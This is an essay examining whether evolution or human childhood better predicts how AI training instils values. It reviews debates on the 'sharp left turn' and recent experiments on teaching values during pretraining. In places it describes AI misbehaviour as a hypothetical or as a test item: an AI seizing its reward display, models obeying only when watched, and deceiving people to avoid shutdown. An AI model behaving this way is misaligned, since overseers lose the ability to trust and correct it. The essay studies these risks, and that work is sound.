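The daughter in the biscuit example can trace her generosity to her mother, and her pleasure in her brother's smile further back to natural selection, which produced the reward system her mother had to work with. That history is the basis of debunking arguments about whether people should trust their values. Yudkowsky and Soares use it to predict what happens when training shapes a mind that then becomes far more capable.

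### The argument in steps

Yudkowsky stated the argument in *AGI Ruin*, which MIRI has on its website, and Soares developed it the same year. Their 2025 book gives it a chapter called "You Don't Get What You Train For", which AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* covers. It goes roughly like this:

1. Natural selection favoured genes by one measure only, inclusive genetic fitness.
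2. No ancestor understood fitness, so none could aim at it. Selection left them instead with wants that usually raised it, such as hunger, lust and a liking for sweet things.
3. While people lived as their ancestors had, acting on these wants did mostly raise their fitness.
4. People then became clever enough to invent ways of satisfying the wants without the fitness, such as contraception and sucralose, a sweetener with practically no calories.
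5. They also worked out what selection had favoured, and knowing it did not make them want it.
6. AI training also strengthens whatever scores well. An AI trained to be kind may therefore want things that merely go with kindness during training, and may find ways to get them without kindness once it is capable enough.

Soares calls the last stage a "sharp left turn", meaning that a system's abilities start to work far outside its training while its good behaviour does not. Yudkowsky explains this by arguing that people can discover from experience that their beliefs are false, but goals are not corrected in the same way. A hunter who is wrong about where the deer are comes home hungry and learns from it. But a man who would rather have sugar than descendants can be right about everything and never learn a fact that gives him a reason to stop. Soares similarly argues that a learner can pick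 up the same lessons about how to think well from many different tasks, but that these tasks don't determine which goals the learner will use that thinking to pursue.

The timing also worries Yudkowsky. By his rough dating, modern humans had existed for 40,000 years when farming began, and even farming did not immediately make what they wanted diverge from reproductive fitness. That happened later, when technology advanced too quickly for natural selection to respond. If he is right, a long record of good behaviour in weaker AI systems gives little reassurance about stronger ones.

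The book's main example is food. Soares told Clearer Thinking that enjoying sugar and fat once led people to eat healthily, but that the small mismatch between what they enjoyed and what was good for them became large when they invented Oreos and Doritos. The economist Robin Hanson, in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), reads the book as claiming that somebody who knew only what selection favoured would have found it very hard to predict that people would like ice cream or sex with contraception.

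*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, another response to the book, criticizes it for relying on this analogy and offering no theory that data could refute. A defender of the book replied to similar criticism that the analogy is meant only to show that the link between training and the resulting wants is complicated. The book's grim conclusion also depends on claims that some of these complications will be hard to notice, hard to fix, or invisible until an AI has reflected on itself or built other AIs. That reading seems fair, but it means that evolution alone gives little idea of how hard the problem is.

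### Was fitness the target?

In 2023 the writer Kaj Sotala disputed the first step. He argued that fitness measures how strongly selection favours something and is not a goal of selection.

He imagined breeding moths. Suppose a breeder who likes pale moths has 100 of them, and that their colour depends on one gene, which has a pale version and a dark version. Each moth carries two copies, and 120 of the 200 copies are pale. The breeder lets all 36 of the palest moths breed, along with three-quarters of the 48 in-between ones and half of the 16 dark ones. If each of these moths passes on 100 copies, the next generation gets 5,400 pale copies and 2,600 dark ones. The fitness of each version is the number of copies in the next generation for each copy now:

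pale: 5,400/120 = 45

dark: 2,600/80 = 32.5

The breeder wanted pale moths and never thought about fitness. The two numbers only measure how much he favoured one colour. In the wild, birds select the moths and the calculation is the same, except that the favoured trait keeps changing. Soot made dark moths harder to see in English cities, so they became common. When the air got cleaner, pale moths became common again.

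Sotala thinks selection worked on people in the same way. It favoured a changing mixture of traits, including the desires to have sex, have children and look after them, and people still have all of these. He concludes that the human case is, if anything, weak evidence that an AI will keep caring about what its developers selected for.

A commenter replied that wild moths did not change colour at random. Dark moths spread when being dark helped them survive and breed, so "survival and reproduction" is a better description of what selection favoured than any one colour. This is a good answer to the first step of the argument, but it does not challenge Sotala's observation that people have kept their ancestors' desires, and the commenter agreed with that observation.

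### What birth rates show

Most people alive today are richer than their ancestors and lose far fewer children. If they were aiming at fitness, they would have enormous families. A population needs about 2.1 births per woman to replace itself, and Byrnes notes in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025) that most countries are well below this. A commenter under Jacob Cannell's essay *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023) put the world average at 2.3, slightly above replacement. Ignoring migration, if women in a country had 1.5 children each, every generation would be about 71% as large as the one before, and the third would be about 36% of the original size.

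Birth rates are a poor test of the argument, though. Selection works on differences between individuals, so an average of four children would not show that people were pursuing fitness if most of them could have raised eight. A low average also doesn't show that people have stopped wanting children. Sotala cites a 2022 study in which only 22% of those polled had no children and wanted none. A better test is whether people take easy opportunities to spread their genes, and Byrnes points out that nobody bids their life savings to be a sperm donor.

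Low birth rates may also rise again on their own. Contraception gives an advantage to any genes that make people want children for their own sake, and several of Cannell's readers expect such people to become more common. That would take many generations, and it would happen because some families had more children than others, not because the people who now prefer other things had changed their minds.

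People limited the size of their families long before modern contraception. Cannell says that people have used something like condoms for at least 5,000 years. Sotala cites anthropologists who found that the Ache, a foraging people in Paraguay, killed about a fifth of their children, and that 54 of 141 births in a study of the Ayoreo of Bolivia ended in infanticide. Foragers have to carry small children long distances, and they have smaller families than farmers, who can put children to work.

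This counts against the idea that modern technology suddenly broke a link that had held until then. It doesn't show that these parents were acting against their fitness, because a mother who has to carry her children through a forest may bring more of them to adulthood if she doesn't try to raise them all.

### Success by other measures

Cannell thinks critics focus too much on how people make decisions and overlook how successfully humans have reproduced. There are more than 10,000 times as many humans as one would expect of a typical great ape species. He compares the loss of control that people fear from AI with extinction, and says humans have instead been more successful than almost any other species. He adds that if intelligence usually made a species stop reproducing, we might have found traces of clever dinosaurs that suddenly died out, or ruins of cities built by early relatives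 of the elephant. But we would also find no such remains if no earlier animal had been that intelligent, so their absence is very weak evidence for his view.

Several readers objected that selection does not favour large populations. It favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, even if the whole species shrinks. One of them described a gene that helps its carriers slightly but hurts everybody. To put numbers on this, let p be the proportion of the population that carries the gene, and suppose the population was stable before the gene appeared. The average number of surviving offspring, compared with the number needed for stability, is

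non-carriers: 1 − 0.1p

carriers: 1.02 × (1 − 0.1p)

Carriers always leave 2% more offspring than non-carriers, so the gene spreads until everybody has it (p = 1). Everybody then leaves 1.02 × 0.9, or about 92%, of the offspring needed to keep the population stable, so the species is dying out.

Cannell answered that his argument doesn't depend on the exact measure, because humans are not a failure by any reasonable one. He is right that the result was not a disaster for human genes. But Yudkowsky and Soares are asking whether selection produced minds that pursue what it favoured, and we can't answer that by counting humans.

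Katja Grace, in *Have we really forsaken natural selection?* (2024), uses a still broader measure: natural selection favours whatever goes on existing, including ideas, tools and rocks at the bottom of mountains as well as genes. By that standard humanity could be astonishingly successful, because it might survive for a very long time and spread to other galaxies. Commenters called this group selection under another name. One also pointed out that people would want to survive and expand anyway, because doing so helps with almost any goal. An AI with a goal nobody wanted would probably survive and expand too, which would not reassure its developers.

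Soares had addressed arguments of this kind in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022). He accepts that people love their children and often badly want to have them, then asks the reader three questions. Would you let someone replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a device that calculated where to settle, if it left you just as attractive to mates? Would you agree to be killed if your atoms went into a machine that spread your genes as effectively as possible? Would you stop caring about your children if they moved into silicon bodies and no longer had genomes?

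Hardly anybody would accept the first two offers, and most parents would go on loving the children. In Yudkowsky's essay *Thou Art Godshatter*, creatures that truly cared about fitness would never have sex with birth control, and grandmothers would babysit until they took more from the family than they contributed, and then kill themselves.

Soares is clearly right on this narrow point. An evolutionary psychologist commented under his essay that the field stopped treating people as fitness maximisers in the late 1980s, when Leda Cosmides and John Tooby proposed that evolution had equipped people with separate adaptations for things like food, mates and kin. A participant in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* thought the point should not be controversial, since genes make plenty of copies of themselves without people having to share their "goal".

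Soares also makes a stronger claim, that if an AI cared about goodness only as much as people care about fitness, the future would not be very good. He expects small mismatches to grow as a mind gets better at obtaining exactly what it wants. Whether the future would be good depends on what else the AI cares about. Parents' love is mismatched with fitness, because it would survive the loss of the child's genes, but it is very good for the child. If an AI loved people in that way, they would be in the position of the children and would fare well. People would be in the position of the genes if the AI's wants were more like a taste for sugar, and human welfare happened to satisfy them only until it found something better.

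### Three learning processes

Pope thinks childhood is the better comparison, mainly because of how each kind of learning works.

| | Evolution and human values | Innate reward and human values | Training and AI values |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is updated | Genes for the brain's learning process and reward system | Connections in one person's brain | The parameters (adjustable numbers) of one model |
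| How often | Once a generation | Perhaps twice a second | At every training step |
| By what signal | Which genes leave more copies than their rivals | Inborn rewards and errors of prediction | Errors of prediction and rewards that developers choose |
| Can a designer correct course? | There is no designer | Parents can change what they praise, but not the reward system | Developers can test the model, change the rewards and start again |

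Selection shaped human values indirectly. It adjusted genes, which built a brain with a reward system, and the brain learned what to value. Pope argues that once we know a person's reward system, way of learning and surroundings, knowing how evolution produced them doesn't improve our predictions about that person's values. Childhood and AI training, by contrast, adjust the mind directly, and both have far more parts to adjust than the genome does.

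He also thinks selection could never have made people value inclusive genetic fitness, because nobody in the ancestral environment had the idea. Selection needs some people to value a thing slightly more than others do, and nobody valued this at all. Turner reaches the same conclusion by arguing that reward can't strengthen a thought nobody has had. Kindness is different, because a three-year-old can be thinking about her brother's feelings when his smile rewards her.

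This is a strong objection to using evolution as a general warning. Selection failed to make its learners value fitness, but they had no idea of fitness, so the failure is weak evidence about what happens when a learner does have the relevant idea. Soares is right that people who learn about fitness as adults don't adopt it as a value, but they already have other values by then, so we would not expect them to.

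In 2022 Pope, the main advocate of the childhood comparison, put rough weights on the evidence about how training shapes values. He gave about 60% to human learning, 4% to evolution and 36% to everything else, including economics and machine learning. He later moved a lot of the weight to results from machine learning and relied less on the childhood comparison.

Turner disputes Yudkowsky's claim that evolution is the only known case of its kind. He replies that every human childhood is another, and that childhood also misses its objective, because people don't grow up to want the activation of their reward circuitry. The optimists' favourite example therefore fails Yudkowsky's own test. But this kind of failure can be what a parent hopes for. A girl who cared only about the reward would share when sharing felt good and otherwise look for an easier source of the feeling. Her mother wants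 her to care about her brother, which is possible only if she comes to value something other than the signal that trained her.

### Why human abilities took off

In 2023 Pope also tried to explain the burst of technology that worries Yudkowsky. Nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies. If a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while the genes get one. Once people could teach their children, some of that learning began to accumulate. Even if only one part in 10,000 got through to the next generation, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as genes.

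On this account, human abilities grew rapidly because almost everything that creatures learned had previously been wasted. AI developers don't waste learning on that scale, so Pope sees no reason to expect the same kind of leap. He thinks progress could still become very fast for other reasons, for example if AI systems improve AI research.

Byrnes thinks this leaves out half of what people do. They pass ideas on, but they also judge which ideas make sense and build on the good ones. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody had taught them anything. An AI that could do the same in every subject could end up in situations very different from those it was trained in, and it would have created those situations itself.

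Pope also objects to comparing ancient people with modern ones, because he sees them as two separate training runs in different environments. Modern people who love ice cream, for example, developed that taste by growing up with ice cream. The worry about AI concerns a single system that developers train in one environment and release into another. Pope is right about learned values, but modern babies are born with nearly the same reward system as ancient ones, so the reward system, at least, did move from one environment to another.

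### A designer who went away

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI development, but he thinks a modified version of the analogy keeps what is worth worrying about. He imagines a demigod called Ev who designs human beings 100,000 years ago and wants them to have high fitness. She gives them a brain that learns, and she chooses its rewards. She makes injuries painful so that people will avoid them, and sugar pleasant, especially to the hungry, so that they will eat. She tests her humans in the Africa of the time, makes some adjustments, and then leaves them alone until 2025.

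In this story, Ev corresponds to the programmers, the inborn rewards to the reward function, and growing up to training. This makes the story closer to Pope's comparison than to Yudkowsky's. It mainly adds a designer with intentions and a very long time without supervision.

When Ev comes back, much of what she sees surprises her. People care about the position of Jupiter and about having the right tattoos. The drive to explore that she gave them leads them to play video games indoors. Some dislike their drives and take Ozempic to feel less hungry or hormones to avoid pregnancy. Byrnes does not think it makes sense to ask whether she is pleased overall. If future people replaced their DNA with some better material, she might be delighted or horrified, depending on what she had meant by fitness, and we could not tell which from the original design.

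A critic might say that Ev was careless and that programmers could do better. They can examine a model's internal workings and test it in artificial surroundings, and they don't have to go away for 100,000 years. MacAskill has made much the same case against the book's use of evolution, and Soares concedes that people who can foresee the problem have a better chance than natural selection did. Byrnes thinks continued supervision matters most. He has less faith in tests before release, because a mind that keeps discovering new things will face choices that nobody thought to test. He also points out that Ev's mistakes look obvious only in hindsight.

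The optimists have a reply to this too, which Byrnes credits to Beren Millidge and Pope. They argue that knowing what one wants is usually easier than knowing how to bring it about. Byrnes, for example, has no idea how to make a super-plague, but he is firmly against making one. An AI that had learned what people want could likewise apply that knowledge to inventions they had not thought of. Byrnes accepts that this would work if the AI really had the right motive, but he doubts that the motive would last through so many changes in what the AI knows and can do.

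Ev's story also suggests that kindness may depend on people having no good substitute for company. Byrnes notes that over the centuries people have invented things that satisfy their inborn drives more and more directly, as ice cream does for sweetness. So far they have found no very good substitute for company, and they mostly still need other people to enjoy friendship, approval and the relief of somebody they have helped. He worries that artificial friends with expressive faces and voices could change this, and that an AI with human-like social drives might find substitutes of its own. If he is right, the evidence that kindness lasts into adulthood comes from a period when little else could satisfy the drives behind it. A daughter with a more grateful artificial brother might share less with her real one, even if her reward system and upbringing were the same.

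### One run against billions

Natural selection has produced a vast number of species, but only one that invents contraception and goes to the Moon. Laplace's rule of succession gives an idea of how much a single case can show. If we start out with no idea how often something fails, and it has failed x times in n trials, the chance that it will fail next time is

(x + 1)/(n + 2)

The estimated probability of failure is 1/2 before any trials and 2/3 after one failure in one trial. The single case of human evolution should therefore change anyone's estimate only a little, unless they also have a reason to think that AI training works the same way. Yudkowsky says there are deep theoretical reasons to expect the same result again, and his argument depends much more on those than on the example.

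Childhood seems to have the opposite advantage, with about eight billion examples alive now. Pope also points out that we can watch children learn and run experiments on them, while the details of human evolution are mostly lost. But all those people have nearly the same kind of brain. Suppose we could score how well a learner's early kindness lasts, and write the score as

score = m + D + e

where m is the average for all possible designs of mind, D is the difference that a particular design makes, and e is everything peculiar to one individual. Studying more people averages out e, but it does nothing about D, because they all share it. Let ρ be the proportion of the variation in scores that comes from design. Then n people tell us as much about minds in general as this number of minds with unrelated designs:

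n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If design accounts for a tenth of the variation, eight billion people provide about as much evidence as ten such minds, or as two if it accounts for half.

Nobody knows the value of ρ. Estimating it would require comparing several designs, so studying more humans of the usual kind will not reveal it. People do differ a little in design, but the evidence from those differences is not encouraging. Callous children and the two patients with early brain damage had brains only slightly different from the usual pattern, yet an ordinary good upbringing worked much less well on them. Pope is right that humans give us a wider sample than a single run of evolution does, but he also accepts that they occupy a tiny region of the possible designs, which greatly limits what we can learn from them about AI.

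The large sample is more useful for ruling things out. If growing more intelligent always destroyed trained kindness, whatever the mind's design, nobody who learned to be kind as a child would still be kind as an adult. One well-documented person is enough to refute that claim, and billions more add little to the refutation. The larger sample can show how often kindness lasts in humans, but the frequency may be quite different in another kind of mind.

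### Hitting a target and keeping a value

The evolution analogy is about which values a learner acquires, and the childhood analogy is about whether those values last, so both can be right. A mother may want her daughter to care about other people, but the girl may learn to want praise instead, which leads to much the same behaviour at age four. She may later keep or lose whichever value she acquired.

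Evolution never gave people a desire for genetic fitness, so they had none to lose. It did give them a liking for sweetness, which they have kept through farming, cities and dietary advice. Soares's argument depends on their having kept it, because if people had stopped enjoying sugar once it no longer served their fitness, there would have been no mismatch. The commenter who defended the analogy against Sotala made the same point about AI, saying that the troublesome drive would have been there from the beginning and would show itself only when circumstances changed.

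The evolution analogy therefore gives little support to Soares's other prediction, that an AI will stop being nice when it reflects on its niceness. People have reflected a great deal on food and sex, and few have given up enjoying either. When people do act against a drive, as those who take Ozempic do, it is usually because the drive conflicts with something they care about more, such as their health. Few parents would probably want a drug that made them love their children less.

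Childhood gives less reassurance that reinforcement instills the intended value than that a value lasts once instilled. A wish for praise could last a lifetime, just as kindness could. The daughter might still be generous at thirty only because people admire her for it, and she would have no reason to give once she found an easier way to be admired.

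## Where children and AI systems differ

Nearly all the human evidence comes from brains of one design, so how much of it applies to AI depends on which features of a child's brain and upbringing are necessary for kindness. Critics of the childhood comparison have pointed to several such features that AI systems may lack.

### The limits of human intelligence

In 2022 Turner and Pope urged alignment researchers to study how people come to care about things. One commenter replied that human values only look stable because humans are so limited, and that people use the word "values" for whatever happens to stay the same in them. The commenter argued that if people became far more intelligent and could rewrite their own minds, different parts of them would stay the same, and these would probably include little of what they value now.

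The commenter imagined an AI chief executive whose reward depends on a display of the company's share price. While the AI is weak, it can raise the number only by improving the company. Once it is powerful enough, it takes control of the display. The commenter saw contraception as a human version of this. People who had wanted sex and children together found a way to have sex without having children, and decided afterwards that their true values had survived. Similarly, the daughter in the biscuit example could stop giving to her brother, decide that she had only ever cared about fairness, and believe her values had never changed.

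Turner answered that wanting sex and wanting children probably came from different past rewards, so neither value had to be a corruption of the other. He wanted to find the principles by which people form values, not to have developers copy a human mind and make it cleverer. Pope similarly pointed out that no bird can lift a ton, but the aircraft that do so rely on the same aerodynamics. This is a good reason to study people, but it doesn't tell us whether human kindness would survive if intelligence grew beyond the human level.

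A calculation with made-up numbers shows how little we can conclude from the human record here. Suppose we start with three equally likely hypotheses and ask how probable a record like the human one would be if each were true.

| Hypothesis | Probability before | Chance of the human record | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kindness lasts at every level of intelligence | 33% | 0.8 | 44% |
| Kindness lasts only within the human range | 33% | 0.8 | 44% |
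| Kindness does not last | 33% | 0.2 | 11% |

The last column comes from Bayes's rule. Because the starting probabilities are equal, they cancel, which leaves for the first hypothesis

0.8/(0.8 + 0.8 + 0.2) ≈ 44%

A second, independent set of human evidence of the same quality would raise the probability of the first hypothesis to about 48%. No amount of human evidence could raise it above 50%, because the first two hypotheses predict the same thing about every human being. This ceiling depends only on how likely we thought the first hypothesis was relative to the second at the start. For someone who began by thinking the second was three times as likely as the first, the ceiling would be 25%.

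Human evidence would be more useful if kindness declined gradually as intelligence increased, because the most intelligent people should then show signs of the decline. The Swedish tax records showed no such signs, but even the most intelligent men in them were within the human range, and none could modify his own mind.

AI's record has the same weakness as evidence. Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. METR, which evaluates AI models, reviewed the claim and reported in October that its best guess was to agree, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. If that is right, low risk today is weak evidence about how more capable models will behave.

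### Unequal power

Another commenter on Turner and Pope's essay thought people treat each other well partly because they have similar amounts of power. A boy who snatches toys at nursery soon meets another child who snatches them back. The commenter pointed out that people are much less considerate of animals, which can't retaliate. A person who had held total power since birth and had learned to settle every conflict by destroying the other side would probably not be kind.

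People vary widely in how they treat those weaker than themselves. They kill billions of farm animals a year, including animals that many people think it is wrong to eat. The children in the Romanian institutions depended completely on staff, and many suffered badly from neglect. But parents have at least as much power over a baby, and most use it for the baby's good. Many people also give something to the powerless stranger in the dictator game.

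So power doesn't always make people unkind. Much seems to depend on whether the weaker party arouses their concern. One vegan in the discussion thought that concern for animals might be an extension of the instincts that make mothers protect their children, and noted that even people who eat meat call themselves "cat moms". If so, kindness to the weak depends on particular inherited instincts, and an AI would need something with the same effect.

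People also have a selfish reason to protect the weak, as the commenter who raised the problem of power noted. Anyone who is healthy and strong today could fall seriously ill tomorrow. The strong therefore have reason to support a norm that everyone has equal worth, and that norm can also protect people who never had any power. But an AI that never expected to become weak would have little selfish reason to support it.

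Pope thought the wide variation in kindness was good news. He pointed out that picking the kindest person out of a thousand takes only about ten bits of selection. Each bit means keeping the kinder half of the group, so ten bits leave about one person in 1,024. If so little selection finds somebody much kinder than average, Pope argued, whatever produces kindness in people must have room to produce more of it.

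Selecting the kindest person works in theory, but someone has to recognise that person. If kindness follows a bell curve, the kindest of a thousand people will on average be about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. If we instead choose the top scorer on a test that has a correlation of r with kindness, that person will on average be only 3.2 × r standard deviations above the mean in kindness. Tests of moral reasoning correlate with altruism at about 0.2, so the top scorer out of a thousand would on average be about 0.65 standard deviations kinder than the mean, which is roughly the cutoff for the kindest quarter of the population. Better tests would find kinder people, but those people would have shown kindness only among equals, and we don't know how they would behave with absolute power.

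The variation also shows only that people can be kinder than average, not how much kinder than the kindest person a mind could be. But Pope's proposal was to learn what makes some people kinder than others and see whether developers could strengthen it. Any reliable difference between people would be useful for that, even if no one is perfectly kind.

### What the learner finds rewarding

If people are kind largely because of inborn social rewards, an AI without those rewards might turn out very differently. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes divides the question of whether future AIs will have anything like Approval Reward into three cases.

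Language models give the most reason for hope. They learn by imitating text from people who have Approval Reward, so they unsurprisingly behave to some extent as if they had it too. Pessimists answer that this behaviour is fake or fragile and will break down as the models become more powerful. Byrnes doesn't know who is right, and when he wrote the essay he didn't expect language models to develop into AGI.

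The second case is an AI that learns mainly by reinforcement, as an animal does. It will have no Approval Reward unless programmers write one into its reward function, and Byrnes says nobody knows how to do that yet. Reward functions in the research literature almost always depend on what the AI does rather than what it is thinking. Even a faithful copy of the human reward might work differently in a machine that doesn't grow up with a human body, at human speed, in a human society. Developers might also leave Approval Reward out for competitive reasons.

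The third case is a utility maximiser, an AI that ranks possible outcomes by a fixed measure and chooses whatever leads to the best one. Byrnes thinks Approval Reward doesn't fit this framework at all, so such an AI couldn't take pride in being kind.

Byrnes illustrates the difference with an 18-year-old who wants to become a doctor in 15 years. He thinks she takes a chemistry class now mostly because working towards medicine makes her proud today. If most human plans depend on this kind of immediate approval, people will seldom begin a plan that everyone they admire would despise. An AI that judged plans only by their results would lack this check.

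In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) is more optimistic about language models. He argues that living things have drives because they must keep themselves alive, while a language model produces text for other people and has no urge to survive or dominate. It absorbs human values along with human knowledge. He also argues that no intelligence could work without values, because it would have no way to tell which of its countless options were worth considering. He thinks the remaining task is to make sure that models apply the ethical values they have learned.

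But human writing contains cruelty as well as kindness, and a model can learn what people value without those values guiding what it does. Heylighen's argument also applies best to models that only answer questions. Developers now use reinforcement to train language models to reason and complete tasks, which brings them somewhat closer to Byrnes's second case.

Baum, Binkytė and Jahn (2026) argue in *Norms at a Price* that a model trained by reinforcement learns "do not do X" as "doing X costs something if noticed", because it learns its norms from behaviour that somebody has scored. A model that always obeys would get the same scores as one that obeys only when somebody might be watching. Telling them apart would require scoring behaviour that nobody observed, which is impossible. They conclude that developers can know, at most, that such training has produced a model that obeys when somebody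 might be watching.

Parents, like AI developers, can't reward kindness they never find out about. Yet in Kochanska's study, the toddlers who tidied up eagerly were better at following rules when they were alone. Two learners can draw different lessons from the same rewards, so how they behave in private depends on the learner. Parents at least know how earlier children with nearly the same kind of brain turned out, while developers have no comparable record for a new kind of mind.

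Developers can read some of what a model is thinking, which may give them an advantage over parents. Byrnes mentions in passing that if others could read an AI's mind, wanting something bad could have consequences for it even if it never acted on the wish. He thinks this might avoid many of the pessimists' arguments in principle, but sets it aside because it has problems of its own. Baum and colleagues argue that if developers keep training a model until they can no longer detect bad behaviour, they select for models that pass their checks. Training against bad thoughts could have the same problem.

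The philosopher Joe Carlsmith questions whether safe motives have to be very human-like. He finds it plausible that AI systems will have strange motives, since they are built differently from people, think differently and already do odd things. But he argues that a system with alien motives could follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. For example, people could be safe with an AI whose aversion to deceiving its users resembled neither guilt nor pride, as long as the aversion held up in the situations the AI met.

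This is easier to achieve than kindness that survives unlimited reflection, and developers wouldn't have to reproduce a human childhood to do it. Carlsmith's argument therefore reduces how much depends on Approval Reward. But the aversion must still hold in situations that developers can't safely rehearse, such as the AI's first real opportunity to take power.

### Values first or abilities first

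Children learn to share in the same years they learn to talk and count, but developers usually train a language model in two separate stages. In pretraining, the model picks up most of its abilities by learning to predict an enormous amount of text. In post-training, which is much shorter, developers turn it into an assistant and teach it how to behave.

Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025), in *From Model Training to Model Raising*, argue that this order is a historical accident. Early models could do so little that developers concentrated on ability, then added values to the existing process when they became urgent. Aydin and colleagues think this leaves values superficial and easy for users to remove. They propose "model raising", in which the training text conveys values from the start.

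Under their proposal, a model would read *Moby Dick* through a narrator who says "Today I'm reading *Moby Dick*" and then quotes the book. They hope that using the same narrator for every text would give the model a stable sense of "I" that tied its knowledge to its values. For example, the narrator might learn about forests from a kind grandfather who also talks about looking after them. The model would start with simple lessons, reading definitions of honesty long before dilemmas in medicine or law. Existing models could rewrite the texts in this form.

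In one sample text, a grandfather says that if you are kind to others, they will be kind to you, and the narrator agrees. The mother in the biscuit example gave much the same reason, and a model trained on such text might discover, as her daughter did, that people often don't return kindness. Starting this training early would not help much if it taught a bad lesson.

Aydin and colleagues acknowledge that someone must choose the values before training starts, and that companies may prefer a neutral model they can adapt to many products. They also accept that model raising may not solve alignment on its own. They don't think the values need to be written down as rules, because children can become decent people without being able to recite the rules they follow.

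In *Formal Raising*, Drechsler and Plump (2026) want to add such rules. They trace the idea of raising a machine to Alan Turing, who proposed in 1950 that people build a child-like machine and educate it. In their version, a program checks possible actions against a list of ethical rules, both while the AI develops and when it acts. Each rule has a priority, such as 100 for protecting life, 50 for truthfulness and 40 for privacy.

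Suppose an attacker asks where somebody is hiding. Telling the truth would endanger a life, while lying would break only the rule with priority 50. The program compares the two actions at the highest priority where they differ, so it chooses to lie. Nobody has to write an exception for lies that save lives. The program rejects any action that breaks an absolute rule if there is an alternative that breaks none. If two actions break the same number of rules at every priority level, it reports that it can't decide, and a human teacher can then supply a new example or rule.

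Drechsler and Plump demonstrated the method with a small C program, but they don't show that a model raised this way would adopt the rules. The program also has to be told that an action is manipulative or dangerous before it can apply the rule, and noticing such things is much of what makes treating people well difficult. The method provides a way to inspect an AI's moral judgement, but it doesn't establish whether the AI cares about anyone.

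### Do early values last?

Several research teams have tested whether values taught during pretraining survive later training. The most direct test of model raising is *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes some of the people who proposed model raising. The team inserted short first-person comments into about a tenth of a model's training documents. The comments judged the preceding text against a written set of values, which the team calls a constitution.

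One version of the model was trained on these comments throughout pretraining, and another only near the end. Both then had identical post-training. The version trained on the comments throughout followed the constitution more closely. In moral dilemmas unlike anything in its training, it ranked truthfulness and justice highest, while the other version ranked learning and creativity highest, as did models trained without the comments.

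The early starter also chose risky actions less often in these dilemmas, and the gap grew with scale, from about 4 percentage points for a model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens (pieces of words) to 19 points for one with 3 billion parameters trained on 500 billion. This is encouraging for anyone who worries that good values fade as ability grows. But like the Swedish study, it compares different learners, and it didn't test whether a model that already had the values would keep them after becoming far more capable. Both models were also very small by current standards.

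The benefit also depended on post-training, and much of it disappeared when the post-training didn't match the earlier comments. The effects of the early training may have lasted only because post-training kept supporting them, just as a grown daughter may still share only because her mother still praises her for it.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) used stories instead of comments. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on text that included about 1% synthetic stories in which AIs face high-stakes choices and behave well. Each test question offered a good option and a tempting bad one, such as deceiving people to avoid being shut down. Before post-training, the model trained without the stories chose the bad option 45% of the time, and the model trained with them did so 9% of the time. On questions for which the team had written no matching stories,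 the figures were 40% and 6%.

The difference remained after ordinary post-training. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model still chose badly 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the other model. But starting early hardly mattered. After post-training, models trained on the good stories throughout pretraining chose badly 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for models trained on them only in the last 1% of pretraining, with about a tenth as many stories.

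Tice and colleagues also trained a model on extra stories about AIs behaving badly. At first it chose badly slightly more often than the ordinary model, but after post-training it did so less often. They suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train away once a model has a clear idea of it. A parent might similarly find it easier to correct a child who knows what cheating is. Stories about AIs behaving well still worked much better.

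One team found a large benefit from starting early and the other a small one, and the reason is unclear. Stories about other AIs may mainly teach a model how an AI is expected to act, which it can learn late in training, while comments on many subjects may affect more of what it learns. Even in the first team's experiments, the advantage of an early start depended on the measure. For example, a late start was enough to make models resist users who tried to trick them into giving harmful answers.

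Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, varied the timing more finely. They began adding safety material to a model's training text at the start of pretraining, after 20% of it or after 60%. Models given the material later saw only harmless text until then. In ordinary use, starting after 20% or 60% usually led to the most reliable refusals of harmful requests. When a method was used to steer the model away from harmful text as it wrote, starting at the beginning worked best. Sam and colleagues compare the delayed start to childhood, since children usually learn language and arithmetic before they learn about wars.

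However, refusing harmful requests is a narrow skill, and a model can learn it without changing its values. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) reports that text from the last part of pretraining affected how models later learned to refuse. The researchers also looked for wider changes in values and found no robust ones. An apparent change in how readily the models flattered users reversed when the researchers scored the answers differently.

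Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, studied something closer to kindness towards beings weaker than people. They trained a language model on a few thousand documents that linked being a good AI assistant with compassion for animals. It scored 77% on their test of compassionate reasoning, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and compassionate answers. They then trained both models on ordinary conversations unrelated to animals.

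| Unrelated examples since | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 40% |
| 2,500 | 48% | 42% |
| 5,000 | 52% | 52% |

The first model lost about a third of its score, although the later training included no arguments against compassion. The second model's score rose, possibly because it became generally better at answering questions. More encouragingly, a model trained on the animal documents also became more compassionate towards people, whom the documents never mentioned, and this improvement remained after later training.

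Brazilek and Tidmarsh contrast their result with that of Tice and colleagues, whose models kept what they had learned. They suspect the order of training explains the difference, because they added their documents to a model that had already been through post-training. But Tice and colleagues also used more than five billion tokens of good stories, roughly a thousand times as much material as Brazilek and Tidmarsh used. The fading could therefore mean that values taught late don't last, or simply that the model was trained on too little material for them to last.

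These models learned mostly by imitating text, which is more like hearing thousands of stories about children who share than like being praised for sharing. The experiments are therefore better evidence about early teaching in general than about reinforcement. They also measured answers to questions, and none gave a model a long time to reflect on its values and decide whether to keep them.

### Moral words and moral motives

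Children often act kindly before they can explain why, while language models can give a sophisticated moral explanation whether or not they would act on it.

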